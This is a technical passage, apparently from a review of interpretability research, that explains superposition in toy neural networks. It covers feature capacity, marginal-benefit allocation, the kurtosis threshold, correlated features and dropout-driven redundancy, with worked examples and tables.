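In one demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained this autoencoder, with two neurons, on five features of decreasing importance. When the features were dense, the network gave orthogonal directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. At $p = 0.2$ it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At $p = 0.1$ it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

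### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A single neuron with weights $W = [1, -1]$ computes $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second.

| $(f_1, f_2)$ | Probability | $h$ | Decoder's estimate | Squared error |
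|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | $(0, 1)$ | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | $p^2$ | 0 | $(0, 0)$ | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the neuron has the same activation as when both are off. The average error is $2p^2$. Storing $f_1$ exactly and always estimating the second feature as 0 gives an average error of $p$. With $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.02 when the features share the neuron and 0.1 when one is dropped. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

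This comparison slightly understates how well dropping can do, because 0 is not the best constant guess for the dropped feature. A decoder that always returns the feature's mean, $p$, has an average error of $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 in the example. This narrows the gap, and sharing then has the lower error only when $p$ is below one third.

A linear decoder cannot get this benefit. The $R^2$ of the best linear estimate of $f_1$ from $h$ is the squared correlation between the two. If $v = p(1-p)$ is the variance of each feature, then $h = f_1 - f_2$ has variance $2v$, and its covariance with $f_1$ is $v$. So

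$$R_1^2 = \frac{v^2}{v \cdot 2v} = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every value of $p$. Half of the variation in $h$ comes from the other feature, and a linear rule has to treat all of it alike. The two features together have an error of $v = p(1-p)$, exactly as much as storing one and guessing the mean of the other.

The ReLU decoder has an error of $p^2$ per feature, which gives

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

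This is 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. With a tolerance of 0.05, the pair is in superposition under this decoder at $p = 0.01$ but not at $p = 0.1$. Prieto and colleagues call a feature's superposition linear if some linear decoder meets the tolerance, and non-linear if only other decoders do. The distinction matters when searching a trained network with linear probes, which are linear models that predict a property from the activations, because a probe could score 0.5 on a feature that the next layer recovers almost perfectly.

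### Dropped, dedicated or shared

Real features differ in importance as well as in frequency. In the case of two on/off features in one dimension, let the first have importance 1 and the second have importance $I$. Dropping the second feature costs $Ip$, dropping the first costs $p$, and sharing costs $(1 + I)p^2$. At $p = 0.3$ each of the three options is cheapest for some value of $I$:

| Importance of feature 2 | Drop feature 2 | Drop feature 1 | Share | Cheapest for feature 2 |
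|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.099 | dropped |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | shares the dimension |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.99 | has the dimension to itself |

Sharing gives the lowest loss if $p$ is below both $I/(1+I)$ and $1/(1+I)$. At $p = 0.05$, this holds in all three rows. Features of unequal importance must be much rarer than equally important ones before sharing reduces the loss, because collisions damage the important feature and the only benefit is representing a minor one.

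Elhage and colleagues mapped the same trade-off by training models. They varied the importance of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10 and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01, with feature values between 0 and 1. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting map has three regions, where the network stores only the first feature, only the extra feature, or both in opposite directions. They call it a phase diagram because the solution seems to change abruptly at the borders, as water does when it freezes. A second map, for three features in two dimensions, has similar regions, including one where the extra feature is important enough to get its own dimension while the other two share one.

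They also calculated the diagram from the losses of a few fixed solutions, such as $[1, 0]$, $[0, 1]$ and $[1, -1]$, and found the same jumps. The trained models are better evidence of the jumps, because a comparison of fixed solutions can only jump from one to another. In a comment that accompanies the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, without the bias. He confirmed that some transitions are abrupt but found that in others the best weights vary smoothly with sparsity. He also found a solution that was not among the fixed ones. If both features are important and often active, the best weights can be near $[0.71, 0.71]$. These weights store a blend of the two features without distinguishing them.

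### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features and neurons, the trained solutions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features to a layer of 30 neurons and varied $p$. Over a wide range of sparsity, the layer stored almost exactly two features per dimension, because training arranged the features in opposite pairs. Other arrangements appeared at other levels of sparsity, often several in the same network.

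| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps between unit-length directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

In the first three shapes, every pair of directions has a negative overlap. When one feature in a triangle is active with value $t$, the projections onto the three directions are $t$, $-0.5t$ and $-0.5t$. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the estimate is exact for any $t$. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap positively, so an active feature also raises the estimates for its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would remove this interference, but it would also erase any active feature with a value below 0.31. Training produces a slight negative bias and longer directions, which compensate for the lost signal.

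The shapes formed by the stored feature directions resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how charges that repel each other spread out on a sphere. This is because, when all the stored directions have length 1, the only part of the loss left to minimise is a penalty on positive overlap, which pushes the directions apart. Larger codes tend to break up into small shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces, which limits how many other features can interfere with each feature.

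Differences between features distort the shape they form and, if large enough, replace it with another. Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon rarer than the rest, and its neighbours moved closer to it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four features in two opposite pairs. Gradient descent often stopped at the worse arrangement, so they had to train each model several times and keep the best result.

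They suspect that the geometry is at least partly specific to this toy model. Shi and colleagues support this suspicion with a related model that uses a quadratic loss, in which one large shared block can replace many small shapes.

### From overlapping directions to polysemantic neurons

The toy autoencoder is a better model of overlapping directions than of neurons. Because its hidden layer is linear, it has no privileged basis, so even a feature with its own dimension would usually spread over many neurons. Polysemantic neurons in this layer could therefore come from both rotation and superposition.

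To separate the two, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives it a privileged basis. They trained networks with ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, and examined the best of 1,000 runs at each level of sparsity. With $p$ above about 0.5, every neuron was monosemantic. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features kept their own neurons while the next three shared the remaining two. By $p = 0.08$ all five neurons were polysemantic, and below 0.04 each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

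This network barely needs its hidden ReLU, however. If the hidden layer has a bias, training shifts every neuron into the positive range, where the ReLU does nothing. The researchers therefore chose a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of each feature. Each feature takes two neurons, since $|f| = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-f)$, so a layer of 40 neurons can handle 20 features separately, but they gave it 100. At $p = 0.3$ every neuron still served a single feature, at $p = 0.01$ some neurons were monosemantic and others highly polysemantic, and at $p = 0.001$ all of them were highly polysemantic.

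Of the toy-model experiments, the absolute-value experiment most directly supports superposition as a cause of polysemanticity. The layer has a privileged basis and dense features line up with its neurons, so an arbitrary rotation does not explain the mixing at low $p$. Many of the mixed neurons had one large weight and several small ones. Nearly all of their strongest activations would come from a single feature, so an analyst who looked only at those activations could mistake the neurons for monosemantic ones.

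### How sparse the features have to be

All these results depend on features rarely being active together. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the problem with three colours in a plane. Red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart, as in the triangle, so equal amounts of the three cancel. A dark red with values $(1/3, 0, 0)$ therefore has the same activation vector as a salmon with values $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$, and no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of red, green and blue are ever present, each activation vector corresponds to just one colour.

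Even then, the toy autoencoder's decoder may not recover the exact amounts. When red and green are both 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU turns these into estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the decoder outputs the right colours at half their strength.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many on/off features can be active at once in the model $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$, with a suitable bias, if the output only has to be nonzero for exactly the active features. If features switch on at random and the directions are well spread, recovery succeeds with high probability for up to about $m / \log d$ active features on average, ignoring constant factors. If recovery has to work for every combination of active features, the limit for the most evenly spread directions is only about $\sqrt{m}$. The first limit suits the argument better, since failures on combinations that almost never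 occur have little effect on a network's performance.

Sparsity also limits how many features a layer can hold. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the layer's width $m$, but if each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, adding features also raises the average number active at once. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that for $d$ features, $m$ must be at least of the order of $-d\,p \log p$. For a given $p$, the number of features a layer can hold is therefore at most proportional to its width.

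### The readout and the list of features

Linear decoders also fail with more than two features. For five uncorrelated features with variance $\sigma^2$, arranged in a pentagon, Shi and colleagues give a total error of $7.5\sigma^2$ for linear projection onto the feature directions and $3\sigma^2$ for the best linear decoder. Storing only two features and guessing the mean for each of the other three also gives an error of $3\sigma^2$, so superposition has no advantage here without a nonlinearity.

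How many features a layer holds in superposition depends on the decoder, and an unrestricted decoder makes superposition too easy. With two on/off features and the weights $W = [1, 2]$, a single neuron takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four possible inputs, so a lookup table recovers both features exactly, however common they are. A linear map followed by a ReLU is a sensible choice of decoder because the next layer of many networks can compute it in one step. But Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the main experiments, reported that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

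The toy model also assumes a fixed list of features. Its loss penalises errors in each feature on the list, whereas a language model's loss penalises bad predictions of text. Whether a real network would keep a given feature depends on its frequency and importance, and Elhage and colleagues leave open how to estimate these in a trained network. The toy results therefore show that superposition helps if a network has many rare, useful features to store, but they do not establish that real networks have many such features.

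### Correlated features

The basic toy model also treats features as independent, although properties of real text and images often occur together. When Elhage and colleagues trained models on pairs of features that were always active together, the two features took orthogonal directions if there was room, so they did not interfere with each other. With less room, they lay side by side. With still less room, or when features were active more often, the network merged them and stored only their shared component. Features that were never active together took opposite directions, since they could not interfere with each other.

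Prieto and colleagues argue that interference between correlated features can be helpful. Suppose two features always have the same value $f$, and one neuron stores both with the weights $[0.71, 0.71]$. Then $h = 1.41f$, and projecting $h$ onto the first feature's direction gives $1.41f \times 0.71 = f$, the correct value. Half of this value comes from the feature itself and the other half is interference from its partner, so the model doesn't need a ReLU.

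This meets the two-condition definition of superposition because the directions overlap and a linear decoder recovers both features. But the data contain only one independent quantity, so one neuron was enough. Linear superposition of this kind shows that a layer uses the regularities in its data, not that it stores more independent quantities than it has neurons.

The width of the layer can determine how training arranges the features. Prieto and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder on 12 artificial features that imitate the months, each tending to occur with its neighbours in the calendar. With fewer than 6 neurons, the feature directions formed a circle in calendar order, as they do in a purely linear autoencoder. With 6 to 10 neurons, they formed opposite pairs, an arrangement that needs the ReLU. With 12 neurons, they became orthogonal.

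They then used words as features, to get realistic correlations while still knowing what the features were. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. With 1,000 neurons, the directions for the real months again formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98. "Christmas" lay near "December", which helped to reconstruct it.

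Both mechanisms can act on a single word. The autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the estimate in 81% of the texts that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive. In a model with 800 neurons and a threshold of $R^2 = 0.5$, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition.

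Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the helpful kind of interference. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for each of the $d$ features, so the squared weights add up to about $d$. Projecting correlated features onto $m$ shared dimensions reduces the total to $m$. In the word experiments, clusters of related words faded as the layer grew wider, but they persisted at greater widths with weight decay. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, and researchers have found similar clusters and circles in them. But a bag of words is far simpler than what a language model represents, and Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

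## How limited capacity is divided among features

In the toy autoencoder, training gave some features their own dimensions, made others share dimensions and dropped the rest. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) analyze this allocation by measuring how much of a layer each feature takes up and working out which division of the layer gives the lowest loss.

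### Feature capacity

The capacity of feature $i$ is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all $d$ features, including $i$ itself, which contributes $\lVert w_i \rVert^4$. Capacity is therefore 1 if $w_i$ is orthogonal to every other direction, and it falls as other directions overlap $w_i$. If the layer does not store feature $i$, the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0.

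| Unit-length directions | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps | $C_i$ | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal pair | 2 | $1 + 0 = 1$ | 1 | 2 |
| Opposite pair | 1 | $1 + 1 = 2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | $1 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1.5$ | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 2 | $1 + 2 \times 0.095 + 2 \times 0.655 = 2.5$ | 2/5 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | $1 + 3 \times 0.11 = 1.33$ | 3/4 | 3 |

Elhage and colleagues had already defined the same quantity as feature dimensionality, $\lVert w_i \rVert^2 / \sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2$, where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1. Multiplying the top and bottom by $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ gives $C_i$. In their trained models, the values for individual features clustered at the fractions in the table. Five features in three dimensions split into a triangle of three, with 2/3 each, and an opposite pair at right angles to it, with 1/2 each, rather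 than all having 3/5.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity $C_i$ is also the squared correlation between $f_i$ and the projection of $h$ onto $w_i$. For an opposite pair, $C_i$ is 1/2, which is also the best score a linear decoder can reach on two on/off features in one neuron. The ReLU decoder scored 0.89 on the same pair at $p = 0.1$, so a feature with a capacity of 1/2 can be much more than half recoverable.

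### Why capacities sum to at most m

The totals in the table equal the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed it. Scherlis and colleagues prove this bound, and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a shorter proof. Let $F = WW^\top$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and suppose that these directions span all $m$ dimensions, so that $F$ has an inverse. The denominator of $C_i$ is then $w_i^\top F w_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of an inner product is at most the product of the two squared lengths, applies to the vectors $F^{1/2}w_i$ and $F^{-1/2}w_i$:

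$$\lVert w_i \rVert^4 \le (w_i^\top F w_i)(w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i)$$

Dividing both sides by the denominator of $C_i$ gives $C_i \le w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i$. Call the right-hand side $\ell_i$. Its sum over all features is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ell_i = \mathrm{tr}\Big(F^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i w_i^\top\Big) = \mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}F) = m$$

so the capacities add up to at most $m$. If the directions span fewer than $m$ dimensions, the same argument within that smaller space shows that the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions spanned.

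The capacities can add up to less than $m$. With $m = 2$ and the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, each feature has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.36) = 0.74$, for a total of 1.47. The total reaches $m$ only if the features fall into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, with the directions in each group spread evenly over its subspace. Ivanov and colleagues tested how close training comes to this total with 3,200 toy autoencoders trained on 1,024 features, with between 16 and 512 neurons and many levels of sparsity. The capacities added up to approximately $m$ throughout, with small shortfalls that were most noticeable for very sparse features.

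### Rotation and stretching

Capacity depends only on inner products, and a rotation $Q$ leaves all of these unchanged:

$$(Qw_i) \cdot (Qw_j) = w_i^\top Q^\top Q\, w_j = w_i \cdot w_j$$

The French and dog features therefore each have a capacity of 1 in both the aligned code and the 45-degree code, although both neurons are polysemantic in the 45-degree code. Rotation cannot cause low capacity. If a stored feature has a capacity below 1, no rotation can make every neuron monosemantic, because that feature overlaps at least one other and two overlapping features always share a neuron.

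Stretching the space changes capacity. In a purely linear layer, an invertible matrix can make the feature directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ orthogonal, which raises both capacities from 0.74 to 1. The network still computes the same function if the next layer's weights compensate. In this case, the low values reflected an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because the layer already had room for both features.

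Scherlis and colleagues offer $\ell_i$ as an alternative definition of capacity. It does not change under stretching. In this example it equals 1 for both features, which is consistent with simple algebra being able to remove the interference between them. The two definitions agree whenever the capacities $C_i$ add up to $m$. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which definition is more useful in realistic models.

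### The marginal-benefit rule

Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions, too few for all $d$ of its features. Many weight matrices give the features the same capacities, so Scherlis and colleagues define $L(C_1, \dots, C_d)$ as the lowest loss that any matrix with those capacities achieves. They assume that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, so an optimal layer uses all $m$ dimensions. They also prove that every division of the $m$ dimensions that gives each feature a capacity between 0 and 1 can be achieved by some choice of feature directions.

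The marginal benefit of capacity for feature $i$ is the rate at which extra capacity lowers the loss, $B_i = -\partial L / \partial C_i$. Moving a small amount $\epsilon$ of capacity from feature $j$ to feature $i$ changes the loss by about $\epsilon(B_j - B_i)$. If $B_i$ is larger than $B_j$, the move lowers the loss, so the original division was not optimal. At the optimum no such move is left, and there is a single threshold $t$ such that:

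- every feature with a capacity between 0 and 1 has $B_i = t$;
- a feature with a whole dimension has $B_i \ge t$, since it would repay more capacity but cannot have more than 1;
- a feature with no capacity has $B_i \le t$, since even its first share would lower the loss less than the same amount does elsewhere.

Features that share dimensions must therefore have equal marginal benefits. This doesn't guarantee that sharing is optimal, which also depends on how $B_i$ changes as capacity grows. Sharing can be optimal under diminishing returns, where each addition to a feature's capacity adds less benefit than the one before. Under increasing returns, each addition adds more. If two identical features then split a dimension equally, shifting a little capacity to one of them raises its marginal benefit and lowers the other's. Each further shift increases the total benefit by more, until one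 feature has the whole dimension and the other has none.

### A worked allocation

To get actual numbers, Scherlis and colleagues use a model simple enough to solve by hand. The network has to compute $y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. It computes $h = Wf$, squares each neuron, adds up the squares and adds a bias $b$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i} \lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_i f_j + b$$

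A network with $d$ neurons could reproduce $y$ exactly by giving the features orthogonal directions of the right lengths. With $m < d$ neurons, it can store more than $m$ features only by letting their directions overlap, which adds products $f_i f_j$ that the target doesn't contain.

The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment $k = \mathbb{E}[f_i^4]$. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

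$$(k-1)\sum_i \big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all the others add up to $\lVert w_i \rVert^4 (1/C_i - 1)$. The loss therefore separates into one term for each feature. Choosing the best length for each direction leaves the following loss and marginal benefit:

$$L_i = \frac{2(k-1)\,v_i^2\,(1 - C_i)}{2 + (k-3)\,C_i}, \qquad B_i = \frac{2(k-1)^2\, v_i^2}{\big(2 + (k-3)\,C_i\big)^2}$$

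Consider four features with importances 5, 2, 1 and 0.4 in a layer with two neurons, and let $k = 11$. The best division is:

| Importance | Capacity | Marginal benefit | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 |

The total loss at the optimum is 7.85. It would be 9.93 if the two middle features shared their dimension equally, and 11.6 if the more important of them had the whole dimension. One optimal network has $h_1 = 2.24f_1$ and $h_2 = 1.37f_2 - 0.79f_3$, so its first neuron is monosemantic, its second is polysemantic, and neither responds to the fourth feature.

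Rotating this network's activation vector $h$ would not change its output, because the sum of the squared neuron activations is the squared length of $h$. The model therefore has no privileged basis, and its optimum determines which features overlap but not how many features each neuron responds to.

### The kurtosis threshold

For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth moment $k$ is its kurtosis. Kurtosis here is computed over one feature's values across many inputs, whereas in the residual-stream experiments it was computed over the coordinates of one activation vector. It is high if the feature is usually near zero but occasionally large.

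In the formula for $B_i$, capacity appears only in the term $(k-3)C_i$. If $k$ is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, the denominator grows with capacity and returns diminish. If $k$ is below 3, returns increase. The effect is easy to see with two features of importance 1 that compete for one dimension:

| Kurtosis | Loss from a feature with capacity 0, 1/2 and 1 | Total loss, one feature stored | Total loss, equal split |
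|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10, 1.67, 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0.67, 0 | 1 | 1.33 |

At a kurtosis of 11, the first half of the dimension lowers a feature's loss by 8.33 and the second half by only 1.67, so splitting the dimension between two features is far better. At a kurtosis of 2, the second half lowers the loss twice as much as the first, so the best layer gives the whole dimension to one feature and drops the other. At exactly 3, every way of dividing the dimension gives the same loss.

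A wrong coefficient for $f_i^2$ causes an error proportional to the variance of $f_i^2$, which is $k - 1$, where $k$ is the kurtosis. An unwanted product $f_i f_j$ has a variance of 1 whatever the kurtosis. When features take rare, large values, $k$ is high, so leaving a feature out causes a large error compared with interference.

An on/off feature, shifted and rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, has a kurtosis of

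$$k = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

This kurtosis exceeds 3 when $p$ is below about 0.21. It also exceeds 3 when $p$ is above 0.79, where the feature is rarely absent. The kurtosis of 11 in the example corresponds to $p \approx 0.08$ and the kurtosis of 2 to $p \approx 0.28$. Whether a feature's kurtosis exceeds 3 depends on the distribution of its values as well as on how often it is active. Scherlis and colleagues calculate that a feature uniformly distributed around zero when active has a kurtosis of $1.8/p$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. A feature that is active on every input can also exceed 3 if its distribution has heavy tails.

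When the kurtosis $k$ is above 3, the most important of the features that share can be at most $(k-1)/2$ times as important as the least important one. That factor is 5 at a kurtosis of 11, and nearly 50 for on/off features with $p = 0.01$. A feature's capacity grows smoothly from 0 to 1 as its importance rises. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, it jumps from 0 to 1, because an optimal layer stores only the $m$ most important features.

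### Differences from the ReLU autoencoder

Scherlis and colleagues compared their model with the toy autoencoder by training both with quadratic, ReLU and GELU (a smoothed ReLU) activations. Both models switched abruptly between dropping a feature and giving it a whole dimension when features were dense, but had a region where features shared dimensions when they were sparse. Diminishing returns for sparse features are therefore not limited to the quadratic loss.

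Whether the most important features get a dimension to themselves depends on the model. In the autoencoder, capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of importances, presumably because features formed opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature shared dimensions with others even when it was orders of magnitude more important than they were. In the quadratic model, a feature that is 2.5 times as important as the other five gets its own dimension at any kurtosis.

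The way features share dimensions affects how many of them each neuron responds to. In an autoencoder made up of opposite pairs, the axes can be rotated so that each neuron responds to just two features. The quadratic model puts all the features that share dimensions into one large group, so its neurons mix many features under any rotation.

A network can also treat identical features differently. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the ReLU autoencoder on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow layers, the features split into one group with sizeable vectors and another with vectors close to zero. As the layer grew wider, the first group expanded until it included every feature. The width needed for this is roughly proportional to the number of features active at once, apart from a logarithmic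 factor. Leaving a feature out adds a fixed amount of error, while storing it adds interference that grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width.

The quadratic model instead predicts that each of these features should receive the same small capacity, $m/d$, because their kurtosis is far above 3. The marginal-benefit rule can still explain the split if returns in the ReLU model increase at first and diminish later, so that capacity brings little benefit until a feature has enough of it to stand out from the interference.

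Guo and colleagues also varied how often features were active while keeping their importance equal. More frequent features were more likely to have sizeable directions. The researchers calculated that, when frequencies differ slightly, the more frequent features get a larger share of the dimensions, as measured by $\ell_i$. Frequency therefore acts much like importance, because errors on a common feature add to the loss more often.

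### Limits of the capacity result

Scherlis and colleagues derive the threshold of 3 assuming independent features and a single quadratic loss. Correlations between features would add terms to this loss that the capacities do not capture. The model also leaves out noise in the neurons, which could make it worth using some capacity for redundancy.

The solution describes an optimum that training may not reach. In the toy autoencoder, gradient descent often ended at an arrangement with a higher loss than the best one. Finding a feature with a capacity of 0.4 in a trained network therefore doesn't show that 0.4 gives a lower loss than 0 or 1 would.

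A feature's capacity also gives little information about what a network can do with it. Since $C_i$ squares the overlaps, two features have a capacity of 1/2 each whether their directions are opposite or the same, but the ReLU decoder can separate them only if they are opposite. A feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1 even if its vector is so short that noise would drown it out. Later layers could also ignore a feature that has a whole dimension to itself. Shi and colleagues stress that $C_i$ is a geometric statistic that doesn't specify a decoder, the decoder's accuracy, or whether the feature affects the network's behaviour.

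The capacities calculated for a trained network also depend on which features are listed. In the earlier example of red things and cars, listing "red" and "car" gives each a capacity of 1. Listing "red but not a car", "a car but not red" and "a red car" instead gives capacities of 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3 for the same weights. An incomplete list makes the capacities look too high because the denominator omits the missing features.

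The researchers acknowledge that they have no general way to define capacity across architectures and loss functions. Their theory suggests that a loss with increasing returns to capacity would stop features from sharing dimensions, but without a general definition they see no obvious way to train an ordinary network with such a loss.

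## Redundancy produced by training noise

The capacity calculations so far assume that every neuron passes on its exact value. Dropout violates this assumption by switching off a random fraction $q$ of the neurons at each training step. It therefore favors storing each feature on several neurons, even if this leaves less room for other features.

### Dropout as a noisy channel

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat a network as a communication channel in which each layer passes a message about the input to the next. A layer's information capacity $C$ is the most information it can pass on reliably, which differs from the feature capacity $C_i$.

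Without noise, the most efficient code packs features densely. Suppose a feature is active with probability $p$, and its value carries $H$ bits when it is active. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that the feature then needs only a fraction $R$ of a neuron:

$$R = p + \frac{1}{H}\big(-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big)$$

The first term covers the feature's value, and the rest covers whether the feature is active. With $p = 0.1$ and $H = 16$, $R$ is about 0.13, so each neuron could hold nearly eight features. This limit applies to any decoder, however complicated, but it roughly matches the number of dimensions per feature in the toy autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues, except where one arrangement persisted over a range of sparsity.

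A dense code has nothing in reserve when dropout erases neurons. If every dropout layer destroys a fraction $q$ of the remaining information, the capacity after $N$ such layers is about

$$C(1-q)^N$$

A redundant code allows error correction, which means that a later layer can restore what dropout erased. Marshall and Kirchner estimate that the capacity is then about

$$C(1-q)$$

however many layers there are. With $q = 0.1$ and $N = 10$, the capacity is $0.35C$ without error correction and $0.9C$ with it.

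The estimate of $C(1-q)$ is based on a proof for a single dropout layer. In the proof, each neuron is an erasure channel, which delivers its value with probability $1 - q$ and otherwise delivers nothing. To keep the same capacity over $N$ layers, each layer would have to repair the message completely before passing it on, and the proof does not show that a network can do this. Codes also approach the capacity of an erasure channel only for long messages, whereas a layer has a fixed number of neurons.

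The proof also uses a code that avoids the value zero, so any zero must be an erasure. In a ReLU layer with sparse features, many neurons are inactive and already output zero, so the next layer receives the same value from an erased neuron as from an inactive one. $0.9C$ is therefore an upper limit, and a real network may fall well short of it.

To check that training can produce some form of error correction, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve information under dropout. They estimated how much information about the input each layer retained, and found that it did not decay exponentially with depth. Because the network was trained only to preserve information, the result shows that error correction can be learned, but not how much of it ordinary training produces.

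### From spread features to shared neurons

Marshall and Kirchner conclude that moderate noise makes a network spread its representations across neurons, and that this discourages a monosemantic code. Later papers repeat the inference, including *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual inputs to language models. But storing one feature on many neurons is different from storing many features on one neuron, and leads to it only if there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own set.

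Suppose each of $d$ features needs $r$ neurons to survive dropout in a layer of $m$ neurons. If $dr \le m$, each feature can have its own $r$ neurons, and every neuron can stay monosemantic. In a layer of 200 neurons, for example, 50 features with three neurons each use 150 and leave 50 spare. Giving 100 features three neurons each without sharing would take 300, so some neurons must serve more than one feature. If no neuron serves more than two, at least 100 of the 200 are polysemantic.

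Marshall and Kirchner compare a monosemantic code, which has one neuron per feature, with a code that represents each feature in several neurons and shares those neurons among features. They leave out a code that gives each feature several neurons of its own. Their comparison supports redundancy, but without that third code it can't separate the benefit of redundancy from any benefit of sharing.

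This kind of scarcity can arise even when a layer has more neurons than features. A layer with 200 neurons can represent 100 features in orthogonal directions, but if each feature needs three neurons, some features must share neurons. The signs of the weights determine whether their directions also overlap. In the idealised ReLU layer discussed under basis rotation, feature directions have no negative entries, so features that share a neuron always overlap. Noise could therefore cause superposition in such a layer even though $d < m$. If neurons can also take negative values, features can share neurons and still be orthogonal.

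### A four-neuron code

Four features and four neurons are enough to show how sharing can protect features. Let each feature use all four neurons, with a different pattern of signs:

$$w_1 = \tfrac12(1, 1, 1, 1), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac12(1, -1, 1, -1)$$

$$w_3 = \tfrac12(1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad w_4 = \tfrac12(1, -1, -1, 1)$$

Each direction has length 1, and any two are orthogonal. Every neuron responds to all four features, so every neuron is polysemantic.

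Suppose feature 1 is on, with value 1, and the others are off. If dropout erases neuron 1, the activation vector changes from $\tfrac12(1, 1, 1, 1)$ to $\tfrac12(0, 1, 1, 1)$. Projecting this onto the four directions gives 0.75 for feature 1 and −0.25 for each of the others. For any active feature and any erased neuron, the projection is 0.75 for the active feature and either 0.25 or −0.25 for each of the others. A readout with a threshold of 0.4 therefore always identifies the active feature.

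In the aligned code, where each feature has one neuron, the active feature survives intact in three cases and vanishes in the fourth.

| Code | Reading of the active feature | Correct after the threshold | Expected squared error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 in three cases, 0 in one | 3 of 4 cases | 0.25 |
| Sign patterns | 0.75 in all four cases | 4 of 4 cases | 0.25 |

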